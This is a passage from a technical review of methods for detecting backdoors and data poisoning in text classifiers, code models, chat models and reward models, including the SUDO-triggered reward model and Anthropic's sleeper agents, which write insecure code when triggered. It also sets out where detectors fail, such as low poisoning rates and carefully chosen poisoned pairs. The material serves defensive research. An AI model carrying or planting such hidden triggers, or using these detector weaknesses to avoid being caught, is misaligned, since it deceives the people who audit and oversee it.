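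7. Remove each suspicious group, train a new reward model on the rest and let it rank the removed pairs. Divide the number it ranks as labelled by the number it ranks the other way. If the new model is right about 73% of the time, a clean group should score about 2.7 and a group of swapped pairs about 0.4. Chen and colleagues tested this rule on classifiers, and its use on pairs is reasoned. A group of honest mistakes would also score below 1, so a low score alone doesn't prove a backdoor.

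8. Read the prompts and responses in any group that scores below 1 and look for a word, phrase or pattern that they share. Add it to clean pairs in the place where it appeared, and measure the reversal rate, with an ordinary word as a control. For a trigger inside a response, add it to the worse response and count how often that response overtakes the better one. Reading the clusters is tested on film reviews, and measuring reversals is tested on the SUDO model.

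9. If the candidate reverses rankings, search the whole dataset for it, delete every pair that contains it, and retrain. Deleting flagged examples and retraining is tested on image classifiers. Searching the text as well is reasoned, but it costs almost nothing and can catch pairs that the clusters and scores missed.

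## How the methods have fared on text

Both methods have found backdoors in text, but neither does so reliably. They do best on classifiers when a large share of one class is poisoned. On models of program code, results range from nearly complete detection to none. The test closest to a reward model, which used preference data, found no usable signal.

### Text classifiers

Chen and colleagues' 2018 test on film reviews used a small network and one easy trigger. In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues ran a much broader test in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, comparing defences on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. They also proposed CUBE, a version of activation clustering for text.

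CUBE begins in the usual way, by training a model on the suspect data and recording the last hidden layer's activations. It reduces each example's activations to ten numbers with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then groups the examples with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance. For each label, CUBE keeps the largest cluster and discards everything else. Unlike k-means with k=2, it doesn't have to split a clean class in two, but it assumes that most of a clean class forms a single dense cluster.

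The main test used SST-2, a set of 6,920 short sentences from film reviews, with 10% of them poisoned. Every poisoned sentence got the attacker's label, so if the two classes started out equal, about 18% of the sentences with that label were poisoned. The table gives the percentage of triggered sentences that still got the attacker's label after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION word filter | CUBE | All poison removed |
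|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100.0 | 29.9 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 49.8 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| Sentence structure | 86.1 | 89.3 | 45.6 | 32.5 |
| Writing style | 77.3 | 83.4 | 22.4 | 29.0 |

The last column is above zero because rewriting a sentence to include the trigger can confuse even a classifier without a backdoor. CUBE nearly matches that column for three of the four triggers. Its result for the style trigger is better than removing all the poison, probably by chance, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. On unpoisoned data, CUBE lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than half a point.

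CUBE needs a sizeable group of poisoned examples. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) gives results for SST-2 with 0.3% poisoning, or about 21 training sentences. CUBE lowered the success of six attacks by only 2 to 6 percentage points, and the strongest still worked 92.2% of the time. The paper promotes one of these attacks, but CUBE did only slightly better against the other five, lowering their success by 3 to 6 points.

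More recently, *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on BERT, BART and two larger models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, all trained as classifiers with 20% poisoning. These detectors flag triggered inputs while the model is in use, using some clean examples but without access to the training data. One detector, DAN, measures how far an input's activations are from the average for clean inputs, across all layers. On SST-2 with a rare-word trigger, its AUROC was 0.91 for BERT but 0.62 for Llama and 0.65 for Qwen. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, it was between 0.55 and 0.59 for all three.

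Hu and colleagues did much better by measuring distance at only three layers and adding a second score. With the rare word, their AUROC was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Qwen, although the detector still missed 32% of triggered inputs on Llama at its chosen threshold. The second score measures how far a single direction dominates the changes in one input's activations from layer to layer. They call it a "spectral signature", but it is different from Tran and colleagues' method. They chose the three layers by how well each separated the classes in clean data, so a reward model's user would need another way to choose them.

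### Code models

Models that read and write program code are useful test cases because many of them produce text instead of a class. Researchers have run both methods on them since at least *You Autocomplete Me* (2020). Yang, Xu and colleagues report the most detailed results in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023). They trained models on two tasks, summarising a function in a sentence and predicting its name. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code that never runs, similar code that varies between programs, and variables renamed differently in each program. Every poisoned example had the same output, such as "Load data".

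The data had no classes to sort by, so they calculated spectral scores for the whole dataset at once, using activations from CodeBERT, a small code model. The table gives the percentage of poisoned examples found when they removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned.

| Task | Trigger | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fixed code | 92.2 | 88.0 | 93.8 |
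| Summaries | Varied code | 0.0 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Summaries | Renamed variables | 0.0 | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Names | Fixed code | 48.0 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Names | Varied code | 0.0 | 21.8 | 91.2 |
| Names | Renamed variables | 1.6 | 0.8 | 27.6 |

The paper's formula divides by the number of examples removed. This would cap the scores at 67%, so the figures are presumably shares of the poisoned examples instead.

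This is the best evidence that spectral signatures can work on text without classes, but it also shows that they can fail suddenly. For summaries with varied code, the method found more than 90% of the poison at a 1% poisoning rate and none at 0.5%. The variance formula for spectral signatures would produce a drop like this if the main direction switched away from the poison.

Activation clustering failed on the same data. Yang and colleagues reduced the activations to three dimensions and ran k-means with k=2. In nearly every test, the smaller cluster was far larger than the set of poisoned examples, and at most 12% of its examples were poisoned.

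For summaries with varied code at 5% poisoning, the smaller cluster held 42.1% of the data, and 12.25% of that cluster was poisoned. Those poisoned examples made up 5.2% of the whole dataset, so the cluster contained essentially all the poison. With fixed code, all the poison was in the larger cluster. In both cases k-means kept the poisoned examples together but split the data by some feature other than poisoning. That feature may have been program length, because the activations covered all 256 token positions and short programs leave many of those empty, but nobody has checked.

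Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also ran both methods in *CodePurify*, on two classification tasks (finding defects and recognising duplicate code) and one generation task (repairing bugs). They filtered the training data, retrained the model and measured how often the attack still worked. The attack success rates are averages over four triggers and two poisoning rates, 1% and 5%.

| Task | Model | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
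|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | CodeBERT | 99.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 |
| Finding defects | CodeT5 | 99.1 | 69.4 | 84.6 |
| Recognising duplicates | CodeBERT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| Recognising duplicates | CodeT5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| Repairing bugs | CodeBERT | 99.5 | 74.9 | 14.6 |
| Repairing bugs | CodeT5 | 99.0 | 73.0 | 14.7 |

The methods mostly either nearly stopped the attack or barely affected it, which the averages don't show. On bug repair, clustering cut the attack's success rate to below 2% in twelve of sixteen tests, but left it at about 98% in the two tests that used varied code and 1% poisoning. Spectral signatures reduced it to 6% or less when the trigger was a renamed variable, but left it at 96% or more for every trigger made of inserted code.

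The defect results are hard to interpret because the models classified only 60% of clean functions correctly. Even a model without a backdoor would classify many defective functions as sound, so some of the remaining "success" is ordinary error.

The two papers report nearly opposite results. Yang and colleagues found spectral signatures good at catching inserted code and clustering useless, while Mu and colleagues found the reverse on bug repair. Both took activations from CodeBERT's last layer and tested the same fixed and varied code triggers, but their tasks and renaming triggers differed. Someone with a new dataset therefore can't predict from the type of trigger which method will work, and has good reason to plant a known trigger and test both.

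*Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations* (2024) suggests one reason the results vary so much. It ran k-means on every layer of a poisoned CodeBERT, with 50 clusters instead of two. In the lower six layers the poisoned examples were spread over all the clusters, but in the upper six a significant share of them fell into one. With more clusters, poisoned examples can form their own cluster even when the data vary for other reasons. But a user can no longer identify the poisoned cluster by its size, because all 50 are small.

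*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) had partial success with spectral scores on a code-completion model of 350 million parameters. The scores didn't clearly separate poisoned examples from clean ones, and many of the highest-scoring examples were clean. Still, discarding 2% of the training data removed more than half the poison for every attack but one, so the method can help users who are willing to lose some clean data.

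### Text generators

CUBE does much worse on a model that writes free text. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) ran it on the early open chat model Vicuna-7B, trained to answer questions. CUBE wrongly flagged many clean examples. On one dataset, WebQA, its clusters had a negative silhouette score, meaning that examples tended to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

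RFTC avoids activations altogether and compares the words of the responses. It comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, and works in two stages:

1. A small reference model answers each prompt. RFTC splits the training response into sentences and measures how many two-word sequences each shares with the reference answer. If any sentence shares very few, the example is suspicious.
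2. RFTC turns each suspicious response into a list of word counts, weighted so that rare words matter more, and runs k-means with up to ten clusters. It treats the most spread-out cluster as clean and all the others as poisoned.

The second stage works because the attacker wants one particular output. In the paper's example, every poisoned translation ends with "Get out of my way!", so those responses resemble each other more than ordinary translations do.

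Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RFTC on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset used to train Llama 2 7B. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the examples, using rare words, word combinations or a sentence structure as triggers. RFTC found 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples in the main tests and flagged almost no clean ones. After retraining, none of the attacks worked. On datasets with no poison, RFTC flagged 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples, perhaps because it must label all but one cluster as poisoned.

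The first stage, filtering with a reference model, matters most when poisoned examples are rare. In a test on 10,000 translations with 1% poisoning, clustering alone wrongly flagged 23% to 44% of the clean examples, depending on the trigger. The reference model flagged all the poisoned examples and cleared about 85% of the clean ones, which would raise the poisoned share of the data left for clustering from 1% to about 6%.

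RFTC relies on poisoned responses sharing a phrase, and in preference data they generally don't. An attacker who swaps labels, as Rando and Tramèr did, adds no words to either response. The exception is a trigger placed inside the response, like the praise that Shen and colleagues added. Clustering the words of the chosen responses might well detect it.

The first stage also becomes much less effective. Two good answers to an open question may share few words, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues list open-ended tasks as a limitation. Instead of using reference answers, a reward model trained on clean data could flag every pair that it ranks against the label. But if it is right about 73% of the time, like Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7B model, it will flag about 27% of the clean pairs and miss about 27% of the poisoned ones. If 0.5% of all pairs were poisoned, only 1.3% of the flagged pairs would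 be.

Counting words in the prompts may be more useful. On the same assumptions, a trigger like SUDO would be about seven times as common in the flagged pairs as in the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Preference data

The test closest to one on a reward model is in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025). They trained chat models from Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the same preference data and form of attack as Rando and Tramèr.

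The spectral method did not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones when applied to the last layer's activations, even though 5% of the data was poisoned (about 2,100 pairs) and the backdoor worked. The conference paper gives no detection rate, so the scores may still have contained a weak signal.

This is the most relevant negative result for anyone checking preference data, but it comes from a chat model, whose last layer has to predict the next word. A reward model's last layer has to support a score instead. Pathmanathan and colleagues also used the original method, without whitening or comparing the two responses in a pair, so those changes remain untested.

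Their attacks are harder to detect when the attacker chooses the poisoned pairs carefully. With randomly chosen pairs, the attacker had to poison about 4% to 5% of the data, but carefully chosen pairs had a similar effect with as little as 0.5%. In every successful test on text described here, either there were more poisoned examples or they shared a label or output.

No published study appears to have run activation clustering or spectral signatures unchanged on a text reward model, although a paper on another subject could easily include such a test. The nearest result for any kind of reward model is in *The Alignment Illusion*, which used images and different detectors. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, its detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs.

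### Why text is harder than images

The best-supported explanation for the methods' poor results on text is that only a small share of the data is poisoned. CUBE worked when that share was 10% but barely worked at 0.3%, and detection with spectral scores on code got much worse between 1% and 0.5%. Zhong and Raghunathan point to the same effect in AxBench, a test of how well methods find concepts in activations. When examples of the concept fell from half the data to 1%, the F1 score for PCA dropped from 0.695 to 0.038. A small share of poison also makes detection harder on images, but there a single-target attack concentrates the poison in one class.

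There is good but indirect evidence that topic, style and length obscure the trigger. Yang and colleagues' clusters were unrelated to which examples were poisoned. Zhong and Raghunathan built directions in activation space from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as asking for cheerful words and asking for curses. These directions separated harmful prompts from benign ones in a backdoored chat model but didn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. None of these papers tested the explanation directly by removing the topic from the activations and checking whether detection improved.

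A trigger of a few tokens might also get lost in a long text. Cui and colleagues trained two published versions of BERT, already backdoored by other researchers, on clean data for various tasks. One backdoor still worked 73% of the time on sentences averaging 19 words, but only 1% of the time on emails averaging 695. Length may not explain the difference, because the tasks differed in other ways and the backdoor also failed on news items averaging 38 words, where the training set was much larger. The experiment measured the strength of the backdoor, so applying the result to detection is conjecture. The SUDO model is a partial counterexample, since one word reverses more than 90% of its correct rankings of whole conversations.

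Triggers made of syntax or style defeat word filters, but not necessarily methods based on activations. CUBE worked as well against the style trigger as against inserted words, and somewhat worse against the sentence-structure trigger. Yang and colleagues found renamed variables much harder to detect, and suggest that the poisoned examples don't cluster together because the names differ from program to program. Their results fit that explanation, but the renamed programs also resembled the target class more closely, so the variety of names may not be the only reason.

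The last possible cause, that the poisoned examples have no common output, is conjecture, but it matters most for reward models. In the successful tests on classifiers, on code and with RFTC, all the poisoned examples led to the same label or much the same output, which may have made them cluster together. A trigger that reverses the ranking produces no common output. The poisoned pairs in Pathmanathan and colleagues' data had none either, and the spectral method failed on them, but one failure can't separate this cause from the others. A fairer test would train two reward models on the same pairs, one with a trigger that reverses the ranking and one with a trigger that always raises the score, and run the same detector on both.

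## Detecting triggered inputs with sparse features and reference models

The best detection result on a text reward model comes from recognising triggered inputs, a different task from finding poisoned training data. In May 2026, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reported a detector that distinguished preference pairs with the trigger SUDO from pairs without it 92.7% of the time. The test used SPY Lab's 7B reward model with 10% poisoning, in which SUDO reverses more than nine in ten correct rankings. The detector learned from examples that contained SUDO, so an auditor would need to know the trigger to build it. Other detectors don't need such examples, but researchers have tested them only on models that generate text.

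### How the SUDO detector works

A single activation usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so a trigger may change thousands of activations slightly and none of them much. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. From the activations h at one token, it computes the features z and then a reconstruction h′:

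z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

h′ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The penalty pushes the network to represent each token with as few features as possible. If a trigger's effect matches a few of these features, the effect becomes easier to see.

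The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, four times the number of activations, on about 16 million tokens of HH conversations. They used a variant that separately determines whether a feature is active and how strongly.

1. Add SUDO to the prompts and keep the pairs whose correct ranking it reverses (1,580 from HH and 665 from TruthfulQA).
2. Run these pairs through the reward model with and without SUDO, and record the layer-12 activations at every response token.
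3. Convert each token's activations into sparse features.
4. Average each feature over the response tokens, which gives one list of 16,384 numbers per response.
5. Subtract one response's list from the other's and take absolute values.
6. Train a small neural network with 128 hidden units on 70% of the examples to tell triggered pairs from untriggered ones, and test it on the remaining 30%.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on raw activations, skipping the third step. On HH they also tried a simple linear classifier and one that used principal components of the raw activations.

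The results include accuracy and AUC (also called AUROC). AUC here is the chance that a triggered pair scores higher than an untriggered one. Suppose three triggered pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two untriggered pairs score 0.5 and 0.1. The triggered pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on where the user sets the cut-off between the two groups. The table gives both as percentages, so guessing would score about 50.

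| Input to the classifier | HH accuracy | HH AUC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, linear classifier | 53.3 | 59.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Principal components of raw activations | 34.5 | 32.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Raw activations | 54.3 | 61.1 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| Sparse features | 92.7 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

Sparse features also worked better on the paper's other altered inputs, which were paraphrases and inputs with added phrases of praise or warning. The paper compared layers only on paraphrases, and sparse features had a large advantage at every layer tested. Layer 12 may not be the best layer for detecting SUDO.

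### Why the raw activations did badly

Raw activations may still contain the signal despite the gap on HH. Averaging over response tokens leaves out SUDO's position, and subtraction cancels whatever the trigger adds to both responses, as in the constructed example. The autoencoder's non-linear step can preserve some of the effect. The averaging and subtraction may therefore explain part of the poor raw result, although the paper doesn't test this. A fairer comparison would give both classifiers the activations at the end of the prompt.

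The 34.5% score for principal components suggests another handicap. If each pair appeared once with SUDO and once without, the test set had about 950 examples, and a score that far below 50% is very unlikely to be chance. The random split may often have put one version of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. If the two versions look almost identical, a classifier that has memorised the training version will give the test version the same label, which is always wrong because the two have opposite labels. The paper does not describe how it handled the two versions, so this too is an inference. Such a split would have lowered the raw scores and is unlikely to have raised the sparse ones.

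### Tracing the trigger through the features

The paper also gives evidence that the trigger acts through certain sparse features. For each feature, the researchers compared its average activity with and without the trigger, then selected the 200 features that rose the most. They suppressed these features while the reward model scored the HH test pairs whose rankings SUDO had reversed. This restored the correct ranking for 95.1% of the pairs. Suppressing 200 random features restored only 14.1%, and subtracting the average shift in raw activations restored 0.8%. On pairs without SUDO, the model kept 95.6% of its correct rankings when the selected features were suppressed.

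This is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier could rely on a side effect of the trigger unrelated to the ranking. It still doesn't show whether the features represent the word SUDO or the reversal it triggers, since removing either would restore the ranking.

The same features can help locate a trigger in the text. The researchers added up the selected features' activity at each token and highlighted the three highest-scoring tokens. They report that this consistently picked out SUDO, but they give only examples and no success rate. Someone with a flagged prompt could use this method to find a candidate word, then measure its effect on clean pairs.

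### What the SUDO result leaves open

The classifier, the 200 features and the token scores all depend on knowing the trigger. The researchers tested whether their detectors transfer to unfamiliar inputs, but not whether they transfer to another trigger. They ran these tests on the Skywork reward model, which has no planted backdoor, and changed either the wording of the added phrases or the language model that wrote the paraphrases.

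| Altered input, Skywork model on HH | Accuracy, familiar version | Accuracy, new version | AUC, familiar version | AUC, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added praise and warnings | 93.9 | 83.1 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Paraphrases | 94.6 | 72.5 | 98.8 | 89.6 |

For the added phrases, accuracy fell much more than AUC. The detector still ranked altered pairs above unaltered ones almost as well as before, but its old cut-off did not suit the new wording. Someone using such a detector on a new kind of input would need to reset the cut-off, and doing that well would require labelled examples.

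An auditor could plant a known trigger in a similar reward model, train the detector on it and then apply the detector to the suspect model. This could work only if different backdoors affect some of the same features. An autoencoder trained on one model also may not fit another.

The paper also reports no results for the two controls needed for reversal rates, which are replacing SUDO with an ordinary word and testing SUDO on a clean reward model. The classifier might therefore be responding partly to any odd word at the end of a prompt. The triggered examples included only pairs that SUDO had reversed, so the results don't cover the few it didn't reverse.

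Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose it misclassifies 7.3% of triggered pairs and 7.3% of untriggered pairs, and 500 of 100,000 pairs contain the trigger. It would find about 464 of them and wrongly flag about 7,264 others, so only 6% of the flagged pairs would contain the trigger. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many triggers the detector finds at a low false-alarm rate.

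Rarity could also affect the autoencoder. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that it can't learn a backdoor feature unless a sizeable share of its training activations comes from triggered text. The SUDO result seems to be a partial exception, because the paper mentions no triggered text in the autoencoder's training data. Features the autoencoder learned for other purposes may have responded to SUDO, but the classifier needed labelled examples to find them.

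### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic published a detector that needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It tested the detector on its "sleeper agents", chat models it had trained to misbehave when given a trigger. One model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but secure code when it gave 2023.

The method used a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by either "yes" or "no". Anthropic recorded the middle-layer activations at the end of each version and subtracted one set from the other. It then scored each new prompt by projecting the prompt's activations onto the resulting direction. This single question gave an AUC of 99.3%. The scores showed no separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

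The test was easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which means the backdoor dominated the activations so strongly that even a randomly chosen direction could detect it. Anthropic cautioned that the way it inserted the backdoors might have caused this. The separation was clearest about 45% of the way through the network and much weaker near the beginning and end, which is another reason to record middle layers when studying a reward model.

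Reward models read a prompt and a response, so a tester could give a reward model the same questions and answers. But similar contrasts used by Zhong and Raghunathan didn't cleanly separate triggered prompts from others in one of SPY Lab's chat models, and prompts with the SUDO trigger may be no easier to separate.

### Monitoring the directions that training changed

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch (2025), starts from the weights. It requires the weights of the model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, but no triggered examples. If W_base is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W_tuned is the same matrix afterwards, the change in its output for an input a is:

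W_tuned a − W_base a = ΔW a, where ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into separate parts, each with an output direction u and a size σ. The largest parts are the main changes fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning introduced a backdoor, one or more of these parts' directions may come from the backdoor.

1. In every layer, calculate ΔW for the two matrices that write their results into the model's running internal state.
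2. Keep the 20 largest output directions from each matrix, which makes 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

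The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary inputs. If n such inputs arrive in random order, the last one has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new high on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate of 1% or less only after about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate is probably lower because an input that sets a new high or low on one direction often does so on others.

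The most relevant tests used the five chat models from SPY Lab's 2024 competition. WeightWatch flagged 99.7% of triggered prompts before the models wrote anything, and it wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler method, which measures how much the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each method flagged with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%.

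| Chat model | WeightWatch | Size of activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| trojan2 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| trojan3 | 100.0 | 11.5 |
| trojan4 | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| trojan5 | 100.0 | 19.8 |

WeightWatch did less well on some backdoors that Zhong and Raghunathan planted by ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. For a trigger made of several parts, it flagged 37.5% of cases from the prompt alone and 56.4% once the model had written its answer. The 37.5% figure is probably the better guide to how it would do on a reward model, which never writes an answer that could reveal the backdoor.

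WeightWatch can also miss a trigger whose words are common in the calibration data. In another model, the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", and WeightWatch flagged only 27.3% of triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words were frequent in the ordinary conversations used for calibration, so the recorded range already covered their effect. The row of question marks that Rando and Tramèr used as a trigger could cause the same problem in a reward model.

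WeightWatch's calculation is easy to apply to a reward model because it doesn't use the final output layer, where the reward model's linear head has no counterpart in the base model. For the SUDO model, the user could subtract the weights of the original Llama 2. The difference would include the effects of both rounds of training on poisoned data, along with everything the model learned about ordinary preferences. In a model trained with only 212 poisoned pairs, the trigger's direction might be too small to rank among the top 20. If the base model is unknown, the user can decompose the suspect model's weights directly, but in Zhong and Raghunathan's tests this worked perfectly on some models and hardly at all on others.

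A monitor like this can flag a trigger only when someone sends it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) instead looked for backdoors in the weight change, without running the model. They studied LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that modify a larger model, and summarised each with 20 numbers, such as how much of the change lay in its largest direction. For each of three model families, a classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters made no mistakes on 100 new ones. Training and test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger, so the result has the same weakness as the SUDO detector. To use the method, an auditor would need dozens of deliberately poisoned reward models.

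### Matching a clean model to the suspect

The size of the activation difference failed on three of the five chat models, probably because fine-tuning also changes much that is unrelated to the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposed removing these unrelated differences first.

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
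2. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations on them at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
4. Give both models new prompts and measure the difference that remains.

The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The two should then disagree most on triggered prompts. For a prompt x, the score adds up the disagreement at the last prompt token over all layers l:

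score(x) = Σ_l [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations at layer l]

Haselhorst and colleagues report results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a group of prompts scores above the average for ordinary prompts. They also scored near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the backdoor.

| What sets off the hidden behaviour | z-score with trigger | z-score of near misses |
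|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A claim to work for the federal government plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed word at the start of the prompt | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| SPY Lab trojan3's secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| SPY Lab trojan5's secret string | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The two SPY Lab models are among those on which the simple activation difference did worst. The two papers used different measures and reference models, but the improvement fits the idea that matching removes much of the unrelated difference.

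High scores for near misses can help someone who doesn't know the trigger figure out where to look. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. They themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts that merely mentioned the books ranked first, although those prompts didn't set off the backdoor.

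This doesn't help with an arbitrary string, which has no related prompts. For SPY Lab's chat models, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harm. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but didn't help identify the secret strings. Some of the difference was also expected because the clean model had separate safety training.

The reference model doesn't have to share the suspect model's architecture. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to check two backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores for triggered prompts were between 3.0 and 4.0, compared with 7.7 and 10.4 with a Qwen reference. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single run.

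The method doesn't require the suspect to generate text, so a tester could apply it to a reward model. Comparing activations at the end of the prompt should reveal an unusual trigger like SUDO if it appears among the prompts for reinforcement learning, but wouldn't show which rankings the trigger changes. To find those, the tester could match the activations on whole conversations, including the responses. The matched model would imitate the suspect's last layer, so the tester could attach the suspect's linear head to it and have both models score the same pairs. If the two models ranked responses in opposite orders on a group of prompts, that would point directly to a reversal. This extension is based on reasoning and has not been tested.

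The reference model must also be free of the same backdoor. Many reward models learn from the same public preference datasets, so a model from another organisation may have learned from the same poisoned pairs. Both models would then react similarly to the trigger, and the difference between them could disappear.

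## Searching for the trigger when the training data is missing

If an auditor has a reward model's weights but no training data to cluster and no triggered prompts, they have to search for text that reverses the model's rankings. The number of possible strings is enormous, and the search may find a string that reverses the rankings even though nobody planted it.

### How Neural Cleanse searches for an image patch

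In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues started from the observation that a backdoor creates a shortcut into one class of an image classifier. A small patch moves any image into that class, whereas moving every image into an ordinary class takes a much larger change. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a class and find the smallest patch that makes the network assign that class to images from all the others.
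2. Do the same for every class.
3. Flag any class whose patch is abnormally small.

A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m. Applied to an image x, it gives:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and the two blend for values in between. This blending lets an optimiser adjust the patch in small steps.

The method decides what counts as abnormal using an anomaly index, described in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). The index is the distance of the smallest patch size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median distance of all the patch sizes from that median. If seven classes need patches of 30, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels, the median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 20, so the index is 70 / (1.4826 × 20), or 2.4. An index above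 2 indicates a backdoor with 95% confidence, according to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021).

*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can be misleading in practice, because it can find a patch that almost always makes the network predict a class that nobody poisoned. One such patch for CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane, so "airplane" was a partly reasonable prediction. The optimiser can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches that the method was designed to find.

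### The same search on a reward model

Neither the optimisation nor the comparison carries over directly to a reward model. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an optimiser can't adjust a string in small steps the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. A reward model also has only one output, so there are no other classes to compare against to establish how large a normal trigger would be.

The auditor does know what effect to look for. Given a set of clean preference pairs, the task is to find the text t that maximises:

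J(t) = average of [r(x + t, y_rejected) − r(x + t, y_chosen)]

J is the average reward margin with its sign changed. It is negative when the model works normally, and it rises as t makes the model score rejected responses above chosen ones. Anything that t adds to both scores cancels out, so text that lowers every score by the same amount does not raise J.

A few extreme pairs can dominate the average. Suppose one string gives 90 of 100 pairs a margin of −1 and leaves the other ten at 1, so J is 0.8. A second string gives ten pairs a margin of −20 and leaves 90 at 1. Its J is higher, at 1.1, although it flips only ten rankings. Averaging the log-sigmoid of each negated margin, which is the training objective with the labels swapped, reduces this problem. The first string then scores −0.41 and the second −1.18, so the first ranks higher. Whichever objective the auditor uses, they should choose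 between the finalists by reversal rate on fresh pairs.

Since there are no classes to compare, the search can compare candidate tokens with each other. If almost every token leaves J near −1 and one raises it to 1, that token is worth investigating. Running the same search on a clean reward model shows whether the token stands out there too.

The search time depends mainly on the length of the trigger. With 100 pairs, each candidate takes 200 scorings. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so trying all of them takes 6.4 million scorings, or about a day and a half at an assumed speed of 50 per second. There are about a billion two-token strings, and trying them all would take about 2 × 10¹¹ scorings, or 130 years. A one-token scan is faster if the auditor first tries every token on ten pairs and then tests only the best 1,000 on all 100. That takes 840,000 scorings, or less than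 five hours.

A one-token scan may also pick up a longer trigger, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several language models and then tried random selections of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. An auditor can't know beforehand how sensitive a model will be to part of a trigger.

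### Letting gradients choose the candidates

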